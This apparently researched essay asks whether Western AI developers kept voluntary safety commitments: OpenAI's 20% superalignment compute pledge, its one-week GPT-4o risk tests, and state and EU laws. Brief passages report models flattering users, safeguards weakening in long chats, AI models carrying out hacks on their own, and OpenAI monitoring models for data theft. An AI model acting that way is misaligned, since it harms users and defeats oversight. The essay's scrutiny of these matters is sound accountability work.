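# Western AI developers' lapsed safety commitments and the claim that their hands are safer

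## The safer-hands claim and the promises it rests on

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2023 they have published a growing number of promises about how they will test new models, what they will report about them and when they will hold one back. In that time, a number of researchers, executives and officials have argued that the world is safer if these companies, or at least companies in democratic countries, stay ahead of everyone else, particularly Chinese developers. Part of their argument is the safer-hands claim, that advanced AI is less dangerous if Western developers lead because they build and release it more carefully than a rival or a thief would.

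The promises matter to the safer-hands claim because they are most of what the public can check. Outsiders cannot watch a company train a model or sit in the meeting where it decides to release one, but they can read what the company promised and see whether the tests, reports and delays followed.

### What its proponents argue

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the fullest version of the claim in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects an "intelligence explosion", a period of perhaps months in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve until they far exceed humans. He thinks the worst safety problems will come then, and that a developer with a long lead could slow down to deal with them. It might wait six months for better assurance that its systems are under control, or move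 a large share of its computing power from making models stronger to making them trustworthy. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A developer two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead could not.

Aschenbrenner attributes the care to the lead, not to American temperament. He predicts that in a close contest the United States would almost certainly race through "no holds barred". His argument therefore also depends on whoever holds the lead using it for safety, which he mostly takes for granted. He also expected the US government to take over the effort from the companies before the end, so the hands he had in mind are not quite OpenAI's or Google's.

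In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar policy by a different argument. He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use the resulting systems for military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that join. His reason is that AI in the service of authoritarian governments "seems too terrible to contemplate". He says little there about care in building models. Anthropic argued from care more directly in 2026, when it withdrew a promise to pause.

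OpenAI's version is the most commercial. In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) answered the White House's call for proposals for an AI Action Plan with a submission that contrasted "democratic AI" with AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. Most of its complaints about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had just come close to the best American ones, concerned state control and the privacy of users' data. In one sentence about care in the narrow sense, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily give instructions for harmful activities, such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft. Those harms are real but far less severe than the catastrophes that the safety promises address.

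In the same submission, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws on the security of frontier models (the most advanced ones), naming SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. It argued, in part, that such laws bind American companies more easily than Chinese ones. It offered a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government instead. If the threat from China is a reason not to have binding rules, the public must rely more on the companies' voluntary promises, with little else to show that they are being careful.

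All of these proponents also base their case on who would hold the power and what they would do with it. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator whose robot police never disobey. According to The Decoder's summary, Amodei's sequel essay of January 2026 added that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Others reject the strategy outright. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, calls it fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests. That dispute is about politics and war, so a missing test report does not bear on it. Someone could think OpenAI's safety record worthless and still much prefer that OpenAI, rather than the Chinese state, have the most powerful model. The broken promises can weaken only the part of the case that concerns care in building and releasing models.

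### Why it matters for stolen models

A trained model is a large file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories were so badly defended that China could easily infiltrate them. He mainly feared that a thief willing to apply less caution could run the copied system through the intelligence explosion faster than its owner and end up ahead. He also worried that North Korea and Iran might get the weights.

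How bad a theft is therefore depends on who takes the model. A thief as careful as the owner would still add a competitor and shorten the owner's lead, but the model would be no more likely to cause an accident than it was before. A much less careful thief would make the stolen copy more dangerous than the original. Almost any thief would add some danger by copying only the weights, because much of the protection around a commercial model comes from filters that screen requests and staff who watch for abuse and close accounts.

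So the case for guarding the weights holds even if one has a fairly low opinion of Western developers. But careful developers are also supposed to guard the weights, and most have promised to. A company that lets its model leak has put it in less careful hands through its own carelessness.

### Three premises

Taken apart, the safer-hands claim says three things:

1. Western developers take more care than the rivals or thieves who would otherwise have the technology.
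2. Their care holds up under commercial pressure, when it costs them a launch date or a place in the market.
3. The difference is large enough to change how things turn out, and so to justify what it takes to stay ahead.

A broken promise is most directly evidence about whether a company stays careful under pressure, since companies seldom break promises that are easy to keep. It is much weaker evidence about how the company compares with its rivals. A company that keeps seven of its ten promises may well be more careful than one that made none and so broke none, and counting only failures would make the companies that promised most look worst. Judging the size of the difference requires measuring both sides on the same scale, and a list of Western failures covers only one side.

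Aschenbrenner argues that a lead over China would give developers time for safety, but for most of this period OpenAI's nearest competitors have been Google and Anthropic. A two-year lead over China does not relieve the pressure on a company that expects a rival in California to launch next week. If Western developers cut corners while comfortably ahead of China because they were racing one another, a longer national lead would not by itself make them more careful.

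### The White House pledges

In July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which Musk announced that same month, was not among them.

The text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight pledges. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack new models in search of dangerous flaws, a practice known as red-teaming. They promised to restrict access to unreleased weights to people whose job requires it. The sixth pledge has caused most of the trouble since. In it the companies promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover:

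- the safety evaluations that the company ran, including tests for dangerous abilities where publishing them is responsible;
- the model's significant limitations;
- its effects on societal risks such as bias;
- the results of adversarial testing for fitness to release.

The wording leaves room for interpretation. "Within scope" means generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" refers to July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every flagship model since then. If it refers to the day of release, a company that ships the second-best model in the world doesn't have to publish a report. The examples in the text, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2, suggest the earlier date but don't quite settle it. The pledge also sets no deadline, so a company can say it kept the promise even if it published the report weeks after releasing the model to the public. But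 a report that late seems to serve little purpose if it is meant partly to show whether the model was fit to release.

The companies intended the pledges to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. A company could now argue that newer laws have begun to replace the pledges, but that argument would not cover a model it released in the United States in 2024 or early 2025.

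### The Seoul commitments

Ten months after the White House event, the British and South Korean governments hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). MLex (2025) reported four additions in February 2025: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI.

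These commitments go much further than the White House pledges. The original signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, each company would set thresholds, the levels at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it had chosen them. It would also describe what it would do when a model reached a threshold, and would continue developing or deploying the model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk down.

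That last promise is about as strong as a voluntary commitment gets, but the rest of the document softens it in two places. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. The text also allows the signatories' approaches to "evolve", provided that they explain the changes and their reasons in public. This lets a company change how it meets the agreed outcomes, but not the outcomes themselves. Replacing one biological-weapons test with a better one is plainly within the terms, but dropping a threshold because a rival has released something similar is much harder to justify, though no outside body exists to rule on it.

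### Frameworks and model cards

A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous abilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for such abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one, all of them Seoul signatories. The other eight of the twenty signatories had no framework on the list ten months after the Paris summit.

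Anthropic's policy, as it stood in December 2025, shows how a framework normally works. One of its capability thresholds was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests each new model for that ability. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot rule that out, it must protect the weights against more capable thieves and put stronger barriers between users and the dangerous knowledge. The company must hold the model back until those barriers are ready.

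Not every framework has all of these parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. A third of the published frameworks therefore set no conditions for pausing development, although the Seoul text relies mainly on the pause.

A model card is a report published with a particular model that describes its abilities, its risks and the tests the company ran. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards. A company's framework sets out which tests to expect, but outsiders can normally learn only from the card whether the company ran them and what it found. Without a card, they can't check whether the company kept the framework's promises, and if the card is weeks late, the public uses the model on trust until it appears.

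### What the law now requires

These commitments were voluntary in the United States until California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, so a developer that ignores its own framework is now breaking the law. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of any large developer's annual revenue.

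The state only lists the topics that the framework must cover, and a company may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no Californian law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026) defends this design, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe this approach, in which companies design their own precautions and the state checks what they report about them.

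Others think California settled for too little. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, one of the first that AI models had carried out on their own. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for a much tougher regime, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would take over setting baseline standards from the companies, independent testers would check models during training and after release, and officials could order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has yet to pass these proposals.

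New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with the state by that date, publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In mid-November, the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law starting in 2027. It is less certain how long the state laws will last, because a US Department of Justice task force has targeted California's AI laws.

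The European equivalent is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties are mandatory, and it gave the European Commission power to enforce them on general-purpose models from August 2026. The Code is more specific than SB 53 about thresholds, requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

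Almost none of this applied when the companies made their best-known promises and, in several cases, broke them. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2025, the only penalty for a lapse was embarrassment. The period is therefore a fair test of the safer-hands claim, which credits Western developers with taking care voluntarily.

### Four kinds of lapse

A company can fall short of a safety commitment in four ways. Suppose it has promised to test whether every new frontier model can help people develop biological weapons, publish the results at launch, and hold the model back if it crosses a threshold. It might break the promise by never running the tests, or keep it late by publishing the results five weeks after launch. It might interpret the promise narrowly, deciding that the model is an update to an old one and so not "new". Or it might rewrite the promise, editing the policy a month before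 launch so that fewer models need the test.

Some lapses are easier to prove than others. Lateness is easy to prove by comparing the promised date with the actual one. An unmet promise about something internal, such as how a company divides its computing power, is the hardest to establish, because outsiders depend on what employees tell them, often anonymously. When a company interprets a promise away, it usually agrees about the facts and disputes the meaning, so the case depends on the promise's exact wording. A rewritten promise is easy to document if the company publishes both versions.

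Rewriting is also the hardest to judge. Some revisions are improvements, because the first frameworks came out in 2023, before anyone had much experience testing for these abilities, and a company that could never change its policy would be stuck with its early mistakes. A revision counts against a company when it weakens its requirements, especially just as its models are about to reach the old threshold. Even then the revision may be honest, and a company that openly lowers its standard has at least told the public, unlike one that quietly skips a test.

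The same questions therefore apply to every case. What did the company promise, and did it speak for itself or sign a joint text? What did it do, and when? Does the account rest on published documents, people who gave their names, or anonymous sources? What did the company say in reply, and does the wording of the promise support that reply? Did a launch, a rival or a budget make the promise harder to keep? Without such pressure, the case shows only that large companies sometimes miss deadlines, and not how well their care holds up when it is tested.

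## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for superalignment

Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead assumes that the leader would divert computing power to safety. OpenAI promised to do this on a small scale in July 2023, a year before he published the argument, and he belonged to the team it set up for the purpose. The computing power was for work on superalignment, the company's name for the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution, and it thought that such systems could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction.

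OpenAI planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and solve superalignment within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the new team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

### What OpenAI wrote

The promise appears twice in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the summary, OpenAI announced its new Superalignment team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". (Compute means computing power, the specialised chips and the time they spend running.) Further down, OpenAI gave the amount as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" and the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It described the team as its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, but added that "we expect many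 teams to contribute".

The words "to date" limit the pledge to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, so chips it bought later don't count. OpenAI did not say how much it had secured, how it would spread the 20% over the four years, or how it would divide it between the new team and others.

Few readers noticed this. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and described the pledge as a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in *AISN #14* that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Leike encouraged the generous reading, tweeting that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

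An invented example shows how much the schedule matters. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, a unit being a fixed quantity of chip time. It had then promised superalignment 20 units by July 2027. It could provide 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Suppose too that the company keeps buying chips, so that its total use doubles every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth. The table gives superalignment's share of each year's total. The last row shows what many readers thought OpenAI had promised, a fifth of the 2023 stock every year.

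| Units paid | Year 1 (total 100) | Year 2 (total 200) | Year 3 (total 400) | Year 4 (total 800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2 a year, then 14 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 20 every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

The 20 units are 1.3% of the 1,500 that the company uses over the four years. OpenAI could therefore keep the exact terms of its promise without using much more than 2% of its compute on the problem in any year. Its real growth may well have been faster than in the example. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the company that it had committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, and that one deal with the chipmaker Nvidia covered at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity.

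If the plan is to build an automated researcher and then run it at enormous scale, OpenAI could reasonably provide most of the compute late, since most of it is useful only once the researcher exists. But the team would still need to know that the compute was coming, and would need enough in the early years to build the researcher.

### What the team received

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in *Fortune* on 21 May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. He had spoken to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all asked not to be named because they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time included a clause that let it take back shares from former staff who criticised it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hadn't known about the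 clause and that OpenAI had never used it.

OpenAI reviewed each team's compute budget every quarter, the sources said, and the Superalignment team's was far below the promised level. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chip capacity for new projects. OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

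All the sources agreed that the team never had anything near 20% of the July 2023 stock. This is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it sounds, because the team lasted just over ten months and on an even schedule should have received only 4 or 5 of the example's 20 units. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained to the team whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% until a large final allocation. The refusals are more damaging, because a company that meant to deliver the full amount by 2027 had plenty of room to approve extra requests in 2024. According to one source, the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

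The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. If this account is right, the team's trouble came partly from a boardroom fight that had little to do with superalignment. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would mean that OpenAI had not funded the promise even while its chief scientist was there to argue for it.

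Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, the month OpenAI rushed its safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o. Leike explained his departure on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

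OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members elsewhere in the company. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them isolated. One argument for the change is that safety researchers who work beside the people training the next model may influence it more than a separate group could. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

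In April 2026, a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more specific figure. In the main passage, which TheZvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

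In the example, a company that plans to provide most of the computing power late uses 1% to 2% in the first year, so that figure alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the letter of its promise. Murati's reported remark matters more. If the chief technology officer thought the commitment was unrealistic, it is hard to believe that anyone was planning to provide a large amount of computing power in the fourth year.

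TheZvi, a blogger and frequent critic of OpenAI, concluded that the commitment was always fake. He was especially angry that people had acted on a promise OpenAI itself had proposed, then were told it could not be kept. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". A vague statement of concern could not have given OpenAI that benefit, and the company seems to have gained it without providing most of the promised computing power.

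In July 2023 OpenAI had the strongest publicly available model, GPT-4, and its closest rivals were American. If a comfortable lead over China makes a developer willing to spend scarce chips on safety, OpenAI should have been willing then. The sources' account suggests it was not, although that account covers only one team's budget, not all of OpenAI's safety spending.

### The reply to the senators

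On 22 July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was spending. The senators misdescribed the promise. They left out "to date", which made it sound much bigger. They also referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment, a change that made the promise much easier to keep.

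Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would uphold the promise, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. In the letter, OpenAI described a commitment of "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" for AI safety over "a multi-year period". According to OpenAI, the pledge had covered "safety efforts" throughout the company from the start and was never meant for a single team. It did not disclose how much of those resources it had used so far.

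The 2023 text mostly supports OpenAI on whether it promised the 20% to the Superalignment team. OpenAI promised the compute for work on a problem and wrote that many teams would contribute. The summary line mentioned the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, which certainly encouraged people to think the compute was for that team, and OpenAI seems to have done little to correct them while the team existed. Still, OpenAI would have kept its promise if it had given the Superalignment team 2% and other teams 18% to work on the same problem.

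The reply misstates the purpose of the 20%, which was to align systems much smarter than humans. "Safety efforts" across a company that runs ChatGPT include filtering harmful requests, reducing bias and catching fraudsters. In 2023 OpenAI had listed such work separately, writing that the new team's research was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models and on risks such as misuse and disinformation. Under the wider description, OpenAI could count compute that it would have used anyway to protect its product's reputation. "Multi-year" is also looser than four years, and without an end date nobody could show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

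If other teams had been getting large amounts of compute for superintelligence alignment, the obvious answer to the senators would have been a figure, even a rough one. The *New Yorker* reporters later asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, the prevention of catastrophes that could end humanity. According to Tech Brew, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may have misunderstood the phrase, and OpenAI does employ people on alignment, but the reply doesn't suggest a large programme under another name.

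OpenAI most likely broke the promise its researchers thought it had made, then defended itself by citing a broader one. The evidence that it failed to fund the team is largely anonymous testimony, but two separate investigations and Leike's public statement agree on the main point. The change of purpose is easier to establish, because readers can compare the 2023 announcement with the 2024 letter.

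### What anyone can check before July 2027

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI estimated that a new system for monitoring its models used roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. The system watches for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour while models use tools in training and testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for it. OpenAI took on this real expense while also pausing some of its training. However, this 20% is measured against the compute used by the monitored activity, not the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and it is used for supervising current models.

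Under the wider description in the 2024 letter, OpenAI could probably count this monitoring towards the pledge. Since the company now has far more compute than in 2023, the monitoring might cover the whole 20% without any new experiments on superintelligence.

OpenAI's leaders have been less exact about alignment research itself. In August the company wrote that it was investing "aggressively" in this research. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI invested "heavily" in several approaches. Brockman, discussing the company's newest model in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". None of these statements specified what share of OpenAI's computing power went to alignment research.

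An outsider checking the pledge would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, how much it has spent on superintelligence alignment in each year since, and which projects it counted. OpenAI has published none of this. Under its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November 2026, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire have begun evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company, but the announced scope does not include the compute accounts. Pachocki wants outside auditors to enforce safety standards across the industry, and embedded auditors could check the pledge quickly. Unless OpenAI opens its accounts to them or publishes the figures, only the company will be able to tell whether it kept its promise when the four years end in July 2027.

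## One week of safety tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the same week Sutskever and Leike left. Two months later, people inside the company told a newspaper that OpenAI had hurried the model's safety tests. This case is easier to judge than the promise of 20% of its computing power, because OpenAI had published its testing procedure and one of its representatives admitted to the rush.

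### What the Preparedness Framework asked for

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, was still new that spring. The company had published it as a beta in December 2023. It covered catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people.

OpenAI promised to test its most advanced models in four areas: cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It would score each model low, medium, high or critical in each area, with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every score with safeguards was medium or lower.

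A preparedness team would run the tests, and a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff would review the results and advise the company's leaders, who would make the decision. The board could overrule them. Outside experts would also audit the scores, as often as the advisory group or the leaders chose.

The framework set no minimum time for any of these steps, so one week of testing did not violate it as long as the team finished the tests and the leadership waited for the results before deciding.

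### What the Washington Post reported

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarizes a *Washington Post* report of 12 July 2024. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressed to rush the new tests for catastrophic risk because the leadership had already set a launch date in May. The tests took one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One source said, "We basically failed at the process."

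Dry runs of the tests had started only weeks before the launch, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). OpenAI also told the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some features to continue safety work. GPT-4o's new voice mode, for example, was still unavailable to most users in July.

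An unnamed representative of the preparedness team gave a franker defence, saying that the team had completed every test, helped by the dry runs, but that the company had "squeezed" the timing and was now rethinking its approach. According to Futurism, the representative added, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

So the two sides agree that the tests took one week but disagree about whether their quality suffered. A letter to Altman from Senator Grassley (2024) gives the impression that OpenAI had conceded that it did. He wrote that several employees had admitted that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols, but the representative had said, "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]".

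Both sides could be telling the truth, because a team can run every test without doing them well. Asking a model a fixed set of questions about dangerous pathogens takes little time. It takes much longer to find out whether a poor score reflects the model's limits or clumsy prompting, because testers have to rephrase the questions, give the model tools and perhaps fine-tune it (train it further) on relevant material. Reviewers then need time to question the results. A hurried team would probably drop this extra work first.

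The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because large companies plan launches in advance and OpenAI had good reason to expect low scores from a model not far beyond GPT-4. But the framework's value depended on a bad result being able to stop a release. With the date fixed, guests invited and a week for testing, someone who found a worrying result would have had to ask the leadership to cancel a launch the whole company was expecting.

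The White House, which had received OpenAI's 2023 pledges, responded to the report by saying that President Biden expected companies to meet their commitments on independent testing and transparency. Ten days later, the five U.S. senators who asked about the compute pledge also asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release. They also asked OpenAI to commit to letting government agencies test its next major model. Altman soon announced that OpenAI was arranging early access for the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body.

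### What the system card showed

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. The company had rated the model's risk as low for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy, and medium for persuasion. The medium rating was borderline. Text written by GPT-4o had been more persuasive than human writing in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. The framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium.

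The card also gives some support to Held's claim of extensive outside testing. More than 100 external red-teamers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and finishing about six weeks after it. METR and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, also contributed assessments. The single week covered only the tests for catastrophic risk. However, the framework tied the release decision to those tests, and readers can't tell from the scores how hard the team tried to bring out the model's abilities.

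GPT-4o's scores were probably right. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* records that in April 2025 the Safety Advisory Group judged o3, a considerably stronger model, to be below the high threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. GPT-4o is very unlikely to have been above it a year earlier. Nobody seems to have since found a catastrophic ability in GPT-4o that the tests missed. Rushing the tests was a small risk for GPT-4o, but it would have been much more dangerous for a model near the threshold.

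The serious problems that did appear were of a different kind. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. OpenAI said its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Another month of the same tests would not have helped, but a test for flattery or more weight on the experts' doubts might have.

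Longer tests could have mattered more for users who became attached to the model. The 2024 card described early testers whose language suggested a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI thought these cases harmless but wrote that it needed to study the effects over longer periods. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A study lasting months might have found this problem before the launch. More time for the preparedness tests would not have revealed it, because they measured whether the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

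That admission came as OpenAI faced a lawsuit from Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint, filed in August 2025, alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch ahead of Google's Gemini, and that Altman had personally overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. The complaint's description of the week largely follows the *Post*'s, so it adds little independent support. The allegation about Altman is new and would be much more damaging if the Raines can prove it.

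The timing fits the alleged motive, since OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google opened its annual developer conference on 14 May 2024. If OpenAI was rushing to beat a rival, it was another Californian company rather than a Chinese one.

### Days instead of months

OpenAI's tests stayed short after GPT-4o. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the report drew on accounts from eight people, and testers of o3 had less than a week. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and some of its concerning abilities came to light only after two months.

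One tester quoted by Windows Central said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important", and called the rush "reckless".

These periods are not strictly comparable. The six months for GPT-4 included time when OpenAI was still developing the model, while "under a week" describes what some testers had with o3. Testers also had much less experience in 2023, and a company that has automated its tests can run them faster. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, made that argument and said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But automation mostly speeds up tests that someone has already designed. It helps much less with abilities that nobody thought to look for, which are the ones likely to take two months to find.

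The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints by the *Financial Times* about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models to see whether someone could adapt them for purposes such as making biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini included a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. That may be true of industry standards, but the complaint was about OpenAI's own commitment.

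The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in training, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. If so, the practice does little harm, but outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim without access to both versions.

Sources attribute the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly also lists DeepSeek, so at least some of the pressure may have come from China by 2025.

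METR confirmed part of this account under its own name when OpenAI released o3 later that month. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" with only simple agent software, and expected that more effort would have brought out better performance. This supports the worry about GPT-4o's tests, that too little time can make a model look less capable than it is. METR also said that testing abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

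### What outside evaluators can see in 2026

METR's access has since improved. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version of the model and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Testing the final version deals with the complaint about checkpoints, at least for this evaluator. METR's summary lists what OpenAI supplied but not how many days the evaluation took.

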